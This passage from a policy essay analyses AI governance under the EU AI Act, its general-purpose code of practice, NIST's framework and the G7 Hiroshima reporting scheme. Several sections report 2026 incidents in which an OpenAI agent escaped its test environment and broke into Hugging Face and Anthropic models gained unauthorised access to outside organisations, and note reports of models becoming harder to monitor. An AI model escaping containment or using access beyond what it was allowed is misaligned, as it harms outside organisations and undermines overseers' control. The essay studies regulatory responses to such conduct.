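By late November 2026, the EU-level bodies were meeting but had only recently settled how they would work. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Advisory Forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office may want advice.

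At the AI Board's tenth meeting two days later, member states presented their practical experience with AI literacy, sandboxes, banned practices and the appointment of market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The last topic suggests that some countries were still setting up authorities they should have appointed by August 2025. Such presentations could grow into peer review, as they did in some of the EU's earlier networks, but the Commission's summary mentions no comparison of results. The Board also decided to elect its chair for two-year terms, which could give its work more continuity.

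The Scientific Panel had a more direct effect on enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel gave the AI Office questions to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. This helps the AI Office question companies that know more than it does. But the panel's members are outside experts, so their advice cannot replace scrutiny by the AI Office's counterparts in other countries.

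### What can change without a new law?

The Commission can amend parts of the Act through delegated acts (Article 97). It can add high-risk uses within the eight areas already listed, such as education and employment (Article 7), or change the threshold that brings a general-purpose model under stricter rules (Article 51). Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Most of these powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

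The Commission cannot use this route to add a new area of high-risk use or to ban a practice. Legislators had to pass the Omnibus to add the ninth ban, which covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The review dates come from the European Commission's *Article 112*, which the Omnibus left unchanged:

| Date | What the Commission must assess |
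|---|---|
| Every year while its delegated powers last | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | New areas of high-risk use, transparency duties and the supervision system |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether enforcement needs a separate EU agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years |

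Since the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but not the reviews, the 2028 assessment will be based on little experience. It is due eight months after the duties begin for listed uses, and on the day they begin for AI in regulated products. A sandbox that opens at the August 2027 deadline must submit its first annual report in August 2028. The report on the whole Act, due a year later, will be based on more evidence.

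National authorities must give the Commission information when it asks, and the Commission must take the Board's findings into account. Local experience therefore has a legal route into the reviews. But the Commission decides what to ask for, and has to propose amendments only "if necessary". Kolt and colleagues noticed that the Act states no trigger for adding high-risk uses. Article 112 partly fills this gap by requiring the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative" method for assessing risk levels, but it sets no deadline.

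### Verdict

| Function | Main articles | Does the Act provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open, provisional goal | 1, 8–15, 40, 41 | Partly. The aims are broad, but standards committees do much of the work of defining them. |
| Local discretion | 2(11), 70, 75, 99 | Weakly. Outside employment, authorities can vary enforcement much more than rules. |
| Reporting | 27, 57(16), 73, 75 | Partly. It covers incidents, sandboxes and deployers' plans, but little of what happens in ordinary use. |
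| Peer review | 66, 79, 81 | Weakly. The Board could do it, but no one has to explain differences in results. |
| Revision | 7, 97, 112 | Largely, on paper. Dates and powers exist, but no local finding obliges the Commission to propose a change. |

The Act has created a network that could become experimentalist. The Board could strengthen the network's weakest part without new legislation by agreeing to compare national results regularly. Until it does, reports may reach Brussels without anyone challenging the reasons behind them.

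The remit of the AI Office and the Scientific Panel covers some effects on society as a whole. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", but the harm must come from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models (Article 3(65)). A qualified alert about such a risk must concern a particular model. National authorities look for AI systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Crum also pointed out that the Act does not address AI's potential effect on jobs, which is central to the economic part of gradual disempowerment.

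Suppose hundreds of cities bought welfare software from ten different companies, and their officials gradually stopped making decisions of their own. Each system might comply with the Act, and no single model would have caused the change. The Commission could consider the change in a general review, and the Board could give advice on it, but no body has the task of measuring it. The Scientific Panel discussed "socio-technical risks" in November 2026 as a possible area of its early work, which might bring it closer to such questions.

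## Are AI codes of practice experimentalist?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to an experimentalist cycle than most of the AI Act. Each company that signs its safety chapter writes its own safety rules, justifies them to the AI Office and revises them as its models change. But companies answer to the AI Office much more than to one another, so the code has little of the peer review that helped electricity regulators choose between auctions.

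The code is for companies that build general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google. The Act states their duties broadly. For example, companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce those models' systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely. The code describes practical ways to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission insists that it adds no obligations to those in the Act.

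### Who wrote it

Work on the code began in July 2024, and the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission, there were over 1,400 participants, from industry, universities, campaign groups, copyright holders and member states. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received more than 1,600 written submissions. The code was due in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the legal duties began, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

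Companies had a reason to help finish the code, because Article 56(9) of the Act allowed the Commission to write binding common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. This worked somewhat like a penalty default, though a mild one, because the Commission's rules might have closely resembled the experts' drafts. The threat ended once the Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate.

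EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in the final text. They fall into three chapters:

- **Transparency** gives all providers a standard form for documenting their models.
- **Copyright** also applies to all providers. One of its measures is to respect copyright holders' refusals when collecting text and images from the web.
- **Safety and security** applies only to the few companies whose models may pose systemic risks.

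### How a broad duty becomes a company's own rules

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) prescribes a procedure but lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable. The company first writes a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which must be above what its current model can do. The company also describes the protections that each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

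A company assessing the risk of cyberattacks might define one tier as a model that can find known flaws in software, and the next as a model that can break into a small firm's network without human help. If tests put a new model just below the higher tier, the company must allow a safety margin, since its testers may have missed some of what the model can do. It then has to add protections or hold the model back until it can justify the remaining risk.

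This justification goes into a "model report", which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes test results, random samples of the model's outputs and the reasons for going ahead. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Each company thus sets a trigger for its own decisions, of the kind that Kolt and colleagues found missing from AI frameworks.

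If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. It also reassesses its framework at least once a year. Each new version comes with a record of what changed and why, which would help an outsider notice if a company kept relaxing its limits.

Companies can also depart from the usual methods. If a company shows that another method is more efficient and at least as safe, the chapter treats it as worth considering for wider adoption. Many duties refer to the "state of the art", so the standard can rise without anyone amending the code. In these respects, the code allows local experience to shape the common standard. But the chapter defines "best practice" as whatever is accepted among providers of the most advanced models, which gives those companies considerable influence over how quickly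 the standard rises.

### Could a loss of human influence count as a systemic risk?

Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four named risks from its most advanced models:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do

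None of these describes gradual disempowerment. The officials in City A, who spend 40 seconds on each welfare claim, could switch off their software at any time, so they have not lost control of it in the code's sense. Manipulation is closer to the cultural part of the problem, but AI could come to write most of what people read without anyone trying to distort their beliefs.

The code could still cover a slow loss of human influence through its provisions on other risks. Companies must also consider risks to society as a whole, and the listed examples include economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Under the chapter, the case for treating a risk as systemic is stronger if the harm grows with a model's reach or is hard to reverse, and both would apply here. The chapter suggests using surveys and community consultations to study how models affect people. Companies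 must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, so they would find it hard to ignore a published warning from either.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is a serious obstacle because it covers only harms specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A cheap, older model may be good enough to process welfare claims, and a company could then reasonably argue that the loss of influence did not come from its newest model. Companies also do the initial sorting of risks themselves, and they have little commercial reason to look for signs that their customers rely on AI too much.

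Another provision could let a gradual change go unnoticed. A company can skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant tests and have no known features that materially increase the risk. This makes sense for weapons, because a model that is no more capable in chemistry than its predecessor probably adds little danger. But a model with the same scores could greatly reduce human influence if it were cheap enough for every office in a country to use. The company would notice this only if it had written a scenario about widespread use.

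### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming the code restricted innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's list.

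A compliance newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), had counted 29 signatories in February. Companies can withdraw at any time, but it is unclear whether any did or whether the two counts used different methods.

Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report their own measures and explain why these are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

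This puts some pressure on companies to sign, and makes the code a point of comparison even for those that refuse. But it is a weak penalty default, because companies that refuse mainly face more paperwork and less certainty, which Meta evidently preferred to signing.

The pressure grew once the AI Office could enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. He describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to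 more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

If Mondaq is right about who received the second set, staying out of the informal talks led to formal questions backed by possible fines, which is closer to a working penalty default than anything in the code itself. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the companies included Chinese ones, but says their replies concerned safety and security. The accounts therefore disagree about what these companies had to explain.

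### The incidents of 2026 as a test of reporting

Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
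| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must submit a final report that analyses the root cause.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

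Some lawyers argued that the Act did not apply because it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

The code seems to cover such incidents more clearly. Its reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and sets a separate deadline for cyberattacks. But the Commission has said that the code does not extend companies' legal duties, so if the lawyers are right about the Act, the code may not give the AI Office a firm legal basis for demanding reports about escapes during testing. It is unclear whether either company sent the AI Office a serious-incident report under the code.

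In November the Commission asked both companies more questions. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If the Commission had received a full set of incident reports, it should not have needed to ask how many incidents there were, though it may have wanted formal confirmation of some things it already knew.

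These incidents were also fairly easy to notice because they had victims outside the companies. If officials gradually stopped making their own decisions, no particular event would start the five-day or fifteen-day deadline.

### What the taskforce does

In February 2026 the AI Office and the companies that had signed the code began working together in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. It held its fourth meeting on 17 July, and the AI Office published an account of the meeting on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin.

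According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed at that meeting how information about the real-world use of models could improve monitoring after release and assessments of systemic risk. This could matter a good deal for human influence, because developers often have some information about how customers use their models, while regulators have almost none. A company whose model drafts welfare decisions might be able to measure how often officials accept a draft unchanged, if its customers agreed and it protected claimants' privacy. A similar figure exposed the problem in City A.

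The meeting also dealt with "marginal-risk clauses", which some companies want so that they can relax their own safeguards if competitors release dangerous models. They argue that holding back alone would then protect nobody. Towns in the 1961 essay on American cities used the same argument to excuse their inaction on pollution. If every company could match its least careful rival, their standards could fall together, and comparing the companies would not reveal a problem. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

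These discussions may lead companies to interpret the code in similar ways. But the published summaries describe the AI Office explaining what it expects and do not mention companies examining one another's frameworks, as the Florence Forum's members did with national arrangements.

### Can experience change the code?

The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by July 2027 if the two years run from publication. It can propose changes sooner in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had recommended how the AI Office should review and adapt the code. Companies would be invited to sign any new version, so a company could decline a stricter one.

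As of early December 2026, no formal revision appears to have begun, but the Commission has published guidance on what the existing text means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk, and provides a checklist. Such guidance is quicker than an amendment. But EU water officials based their guidance on comparisons of national practice, whereas this report relies on legal analysis and on good practice in other safety-critical industries. It is therefore weaker evidence that companies' experience under the code is shaping the rules.

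### The code on marking AI-generated content

In 2026 the Commission also invited companies to sign a code on marking AI-generated content, which supports the Act's duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI output. This code covers finished systems and their output, while the general-purpose code covers the underlying models. Companies that make marking and detection tools can also sign. According to the European Commission, companies had to sign by 22 July to appear on the first public list of signatories.

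Marking should be easier to check from outside. A journalist or a rival company can generate a hundred pictures with a public service, edit them slightly and count how many still carry a readable mark. This check doesn't require access to confidential reports, so peers can compare results even if the companies object.

Marks could also help with a small part of the wider problem. If most AI systems marked their output reliably, researchers could estimate how the share of AI-made material in news or advertising was changing. Unmarked material would make the estimate too low, and the share alone would not show whether people had less influence over their culture. But researchers could repeat the measurement every year.

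### Can peers compare confidential reports?

Peer review depends on companies seeing each other's results and reasons, but companies send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence. They publish summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. Managers from the other cities could read City A's files, but Google's safety staff have no right under the code to read OpenAI's report or question its authors.

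Defenders of the code can reply that some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a weapon might itself be dangerous. The AI Office can compare the reports it receives and raise the differences with each company. Some independent evaluators also get free access to the most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI has publicly described how its safety work lines up with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

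This justifies keeping dangerous details secret, but not hiding where each company sets its limits. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that safety depends on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She argues that companies don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public classification that would make them visible without dictating what companies decide.

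Such a classification could do part of what intercalibration does for rivers. Without something like it, two companies could both report that a model is below their second tier and mean different things. The third draft of the code left out performance indicators, with a note that readers should not expect any in the final version, so companies have few common figures to compare.

### Did the companies write their own duties?

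AI companies helped draft the code, and those that sign the safety chapter also propose their own risk tiers. Critics can fairly say that this gives companies influence over both the rules and how they are applied. A company could set a tier just beyond anything it expects to build soon, or choose tests that its models tend to pass.

But companies were only some of the 1,400 participants, and independent experts wrote the text. Experimentalist governance also needs the people being regulated to help define the goal. Electricity companies did so in the Florence Forum, which still reached agreements that threatened some of them.

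The code is less experimentalist in how it is applied than in how it was drafted. Campaign groups, academics and copyright holders could comment on the code, but the taskforce that discusses how to apply it is made up of the AI Office and the companies that signed. The Florence Forum, by contrast, continued to include consumer groups and academics. A company may survey people whose benefits or jobs depend on AI decisions for its risk assessment, but those people have no place in the taskforce, where they could object to the company's conclusions. The taskforce could open some of its meetings to outsiders without a new law.

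### Can the AI Office judge what it receives?

The companies know far more about their models than the AI Office does, and a regulator that can't tell a good explanation from a bad one may check only whether reports are complete. The welfare ministry in the example of the four cities had the same disadvantage, but it could rely on the other cities to ask good questions. The AI Office cannot yet rely on rival companies to do this, so it needs more expertise of its own.

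The AI Office has some capacity to oversee companies. The Scientific Panel helps it question them, and one of the panel's members is Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-wrote the code's safety chapter. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which could bring in information that developers would rather not report. The AI Office can also test models itself and ask companies to correct problems. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

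The 2026 incidents partly support this reply. The AI Office understood enough to recognise that the companies' first explanations were inadequate, but it depended on the companies to supply the missing information.

Supporters of an open letter described by Uuk, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such teams could check whether a company had tested its model properly, but they would learn much less about the hospitals, banks and welfare offices that use the model, where a loss of human influence would mainly happen.

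## What do voluntary frameworks such as NIST's leave out?

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a free, voluntary guide to managing AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and standards. It covers any organisation that builds or uses AI, including hospitals, banks and welfare offices. Like an experimentalist cycle, it sets broad aims and lets each organisation decide how to meet them. But users don't have to report their results, nobody has the job of comparing them, and NIST can revise the text without knowing what users found.

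### How the framework works

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law. NIST wrote it after three workshops and two rounds of comments on drafts, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The aim is "trustworthy" AI, which NIST describes through qualities such as safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The framework divides the work into four functions:

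- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out what an AI system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

The governing function applies to everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three functions can apply to a single system. A separate playbook suggests practical steps for each function. Anyone can email NIST comments on the playbook, and NIST promised to incorporate them twice a year.

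Organisations can also adapt the framework to a particular sector or technology by writing a profile. A hiring profile, for example, would explain what the four functions mean for software that sorts job applications. An organisation can write one profile of how it manages AI now and another of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gap. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) does not prescribe a template, so profiles are easy to tailor. They are also hard to compare, because two hospitals might describe their oversight of the same software under different headings and with different figures.

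In July 2024, NIST published its own profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The profile describes twelve risks, including confident but false answers and people relying too heavily on a system, and gives about 35 pages of suggested actions for managing them. Organisations choose the actions that suit their goals and priorities.

### A revision ordered from above

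As of early December 2026, the 2023 text is still current; NIST is revising it but does not appear to have published a new draft. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes reflect an elected government's priorities rather than a finding about how the framework had worked. The EU's planned revision of its water law began in a similar way. NIST may still add lessons from users to the new version.

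NIST has been working on additions. It released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile in December 2025 and announced a profile for critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In the summer of 2026, it published drafts on documenting and evaluating AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the evaluation draft explains how an organisation can build tests around its own objectives.

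NIST invited public comments on these drafts, which is the main way outsiders can influence its guidance. Comments can expose unclear wording or a missing risk, but they are a weak substitute for reports because commenters choose what to mention and don't have to say whether they have tried the advice. Large companies and trade associations can also spare staff to write comments more easily than a small hospital can.

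In a roadmap published alongside its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST said it would work with users and evaluation experts on ways to "capture, evaluate, and share insights", which would contribute to revisions. Its involvement would depend partly on resources. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) also left measuring the framework's results to future work, and only encouraged users to evaluate their own results. Kolt and colleagues found that the framework, like others they examined, has procedures for change but doesn't describe the information that should trigger them.

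### Where a hospital's finding stops

Suppose an American hospital uses AI to propose which emergency patients can safely wait, and a nurse makes the final decision. The hospital follows the framework conscientiously. When its staff map the system, they record that nurses might come to rely on it too much, so they measure how often nurses change its proposals. Nurses change 12% of them in the first month and 3% a year later.

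The software may have improved, so the hospital runs the same blind check as the four cities in the welfare example. Nurses reassess 200 earlier cases and disagree with the software in 22 (11%), so they now seem to be deferring to it. Like City C, the hospital requires staff to record their own view before the proposal appears. The share of proposals that staff change rises to 9%, and the board makes the procedure permanent.

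All four functions have worked, and the hospital has learned something that other hospitals could use. But the framework does not require it to tell them. Its staff could publish a profile or send NIST a comment, but they may be too busy to do either. A hospital in the next town could use the same software for years without checking how often its nurses disagree. A third hospital might have tried the first hospital's procedure and found that it delayed urgent care on crowded evenings. Nobody would compare those two hospitals' results and ask why they differed.

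If the first hospital did write to NIST, the agency would have one account and no comparable figures from other hospitals. It might reasonably add a suggestion to the playbook, but it could not tell whether the procedure works in most hospitals. Laws may require hospitals to report injuries, but here the staff found the problem before they knew of any injury.

### A simulated test inside a lending company

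The hospital's managers had the power to change how nurses worked, but staff who notice a problem often lack that power. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) tested whether the framework helps such staff get a response. The study simulated staff by giving the language model GPT-5.5 the framework and telling it to play one of four roles in consumer lending: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, or the person responsible for an AI system.

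Each simulated employee dealt with either a conventional model that scored the risk of lending to an applicant or an AI assistant, or "copilot", that helped staff assess applications. The employee also faced one of three problems: a badly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, or staff drifting from the intended procedure and relying too much on the system. Five responses for each of the 24 combinations gave 120 in total.

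A language model then scored the responses. All 120 received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable work and identifying who was responsible. But only 57 produced what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning the work improved the organisation's ability to notice, decide or correct something. All 30 responses from top executives did, compared with 18 from business-line executives, six from middle managers and three from people responsible for a system.

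Even fewer responses, 22 of the 120, plausibly reduced a risk. The results varied by problem and system:

| Problem | Risk model: governance value | Risk model: risk reduced | Copilot: governance value | Copilot: risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly justified refusal | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Apparent disparity | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Drift and overreliance | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

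The last row is closest to the hospital's problem. Managers can adjust a risk model's thresholds or check its scores. A copilot affects which facts staff notice and how they explain their decisions, so it is harder to say what a manager should correct. The scorer judged that the framework fully fitted the situation in 16 of the 20 copilot responses about overreliance, but none of the 20 received full marks for reducing the risk.

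The study is weak evidence about real companies because it involved no real employees. It shows how one model writes about organisations and how a language model judges the result. The gap between executives and other staff is also partly due to the scoring, which required a response to have a connection to somebody who could change something, usually a top executive. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge the lack of real teams and describe their scoring as a way to develop theory, not a validated measurement. They plausibly conclude that a company can produce policies, dashboards and meetings without changing how anyone uses AI. They did not examine whether a lesson that changed one company would reach another.

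### When a law or contract refers to the framework

Laws and contracts can give a voluntary framework legal force. A state law could protect companies that follow the framework from some penalties, or a government agency could require its suppliers to follow it. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that regulators, federal agencies and people suing companies could come to treat the draft cybersecurity profile as a benchmark. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial blog, claims that some federal contracts already refer to the main framework.

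Such rules would give companies a stronger reason to use the framework, but would not by themselves show whether it works. A company that wants legal protection needs documents showing that it followed the steps. It has much less reason to share an embarrassing result, which an opponent might use in court. If the hospital had received legal protection for having an oversight policy, its lawyers might have preferred that nobody count how often nurses changed a proposal.

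Laws that refer to NIST's framework can also make it harder to revise. If a law names the 2023 version, companies may keep following that version after NIST has found a better approach. If the law names the latest version, any change the White House orders could alter legal duties in a state whose legislators never voted on the change.

A public buyer could avoid part of this problem by writing the missing steps into its contracts. For instance, a state that pays for hospital software could require every hospital to report what share of the software's proposals nurses change and what share they disagree with in a blind sample. The state could then bring the hospitals together once a year to explain the differences between their figures.

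### Public reports under the Hiroshima Process

Another voluntary scheme does make public what companies report. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions, which it launched in February 2025.

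The questions cover subjects such as how a company identifies risks, protects its systems and deals with incidents. The OECD publishes the full answers under each organisation's name, which goes further than the summaries companies publish under the EU code of practice. Outsiders can therefore compare how rival companies describe their work.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 are Japanese, probably because Japan helped start the process. The OECD published reports from the first 19 organisations in April 2025 and later analysed 25 reports. The organisations that reported included universities and advisory firms as well as technology companies, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts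 among leading AI developers*.

The reports are hard to compare in detail. UDLAP, a Mexican university, explains that organisations describe their practices in narrative form. Two companies might both write that they attack their own models to find weaknesses, even if one spent two days on it and the other three months. Companies can also choose different examples and leave out unsuccessful methods. A common set of figures would help, though companies would first have to agree on what to count.

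The OECD reviews the reports as a group, and its 2025 analysis found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for and reduce risks. The analysis covers what companies say they do, but not whether it works. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD also stresses that listing a company does not mean endorsing or certifying it. The OECD's descriptions of the scheme include "peer learning" as an aim, but they don't mention any meeting where one company must answer another's questions.

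The OECD has revised the questionnaire in response to feedback and another pilot. The 2026 version is simpler, partly so that smaller firms can take part, and is also open to organisations that use AI. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will contribute to the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Experience has therefore changed how organisations report, but it is less clear that the reports have changed what the G7 considers good conduct.

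### Do voluntary frameworks bring wider use and more honesty?

Defenders of voluntary frameworks argue that more organisations will use guidance if it carries no penalties. A small clinic that could not afford a lawyer can still follow a few useful steps from NIST's framework. Organisations may also assess themselves more honestly if nobody will punish them for what they find. The hospital might never have measured its nurses' reliance on AI if it had expected to report the 3% figure to a regulator.

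The claim about wider use is hard to test, because users of NIST's framework don't have to register or report. The framework is well known, but a 2025 study by Kolo, cited by Simons and Broniatowski, points to a gap between knowing about it and adopting it. The Hiroshima questionnaire received 25 reports in its first round, while 21 companies had signed the whole EU code by September 2026. The comparison is rough because the two schemes are open to different organisations, but it gives little sign that removing the legal pressure greatly increases participation.

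There is even less evidence on honesty, since outsiders can't read private assessments. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports on its *Reporting Framework* page that organisations that completed the Hiroshima questionnaire described several internal benefits. These are volunteers' own accounts, published by a government that helped create the scheme. They partly undermine the argument for keeping results private, because the organisations reported benefits even though they had to publish their answers.

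Using a framework also does not necessarily reduce harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that risk management for the most advanced AI works in practice. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), which draws on that report, proposes that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months, including any incidents and near misses. A hospital could adopt this schedule without waiting for NIST, but it would review only its own experience.

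In November 2026, NIST published the results of a workshop on AI incidents and announced a community in which organisations will share lessons from them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST will also study what information organisations need to report. The community might become a place for peer review, but it focuses on attacks, malfunctions and harmful actions by AI. It would probably not cover the hospital's case, because the software there had done nothing unusual.

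An earlier project comes closer to what the hospital would need. NIST reported that members of a NIST consortium worked on a voluntary template for sharing risk management data under the generative AI profile. NIST has since broadened the consortium, and it is unclear whether organisations use the template. Hospitals could use a similar template to send their figures to a trusted body, which would remove the hospitals' names before comparing the figures. This would keep much of the privacy that defenders value, and it would give the hospital in the next town a reason to check its own nurses' decisions.

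## Can local reports reveal a society-wide loss of human influence?

Local reports could reveal part of a society-wide loss of human influence, but they would miss some of it even if every office reported honestly. If hundreds of hospitals and welfare offices shared figures on how often their staff change an AI system's proposals, adding these up would expose a decline too small for any one office to notice. The total would still contain any mistake that all the offices made, and it could miss the effect of work moving from one part of society to another. Kolt and colleagues borrow a general point from the social scientist Herbert Simon that, in a complex system, it is not easy to work out the properties of the whole even from knowledge of the parts and how they interact.

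The calculations below use invented figures to show how each problem arises and whether more reporting would solve it.

### Declines too small for one office to notice

Suppose staff in each of 400 welfare offices change 10% of the AI's proposals, and this share falls by 0.5 percentage points a year everywhere. Each office works out its share from about 56 randomly chosen cases a year. In so small a sample, luck typically puts the figure about 4 points away from the true share:

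error = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.04

After five years the true share has fallen by 2.5 points, to 7.5%. An office that compares its first figure with its latest has to allow for the error in both:

error of the change = √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

In a single office, the chance error is more than twice as large as the 2.5-point fall, so roughly a third of the offices would record no fall. Pooling the figures from all 400 offices cancels out most of the chance errors. The error shrinks by a factor of 20, the square root of 400, to about 0.28 points, which makes the fall unmistakable.

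Statisticians usually trust a change only when it is about twice its error. The pooled figures would meet that standard after two years. A single office would need about 23 years if it compared only its first and latest figures, and by then its staff would have stopped changing proposals altogether. Fitting a trend line to all its yearly figures would shorten the wait to about 15 years.

Pooling local reports works only if the offices count the same thing, which requires intercalibration (checking that their measurements are comparable). Peer review cannot replace intercalibration because it compares offices with one another, and no office would stand out if human influence declined at the same rate in all 400.

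### Mistakes that every office shares

An update to the offices' software might start counting spelling corrections as changed decisions. A year later, the ministry might reword its reporting form. Suppose such changes push every office's figure up or down by about 2 points, by a different amount each year. Pooling does not cancel this error, because it is the same everywhere. For *n* offices:

error of the change = √(2 × (4² ÷ *n* + 2²))

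| Offices pooled | Error of the change without a shared mistake | Error of the change with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
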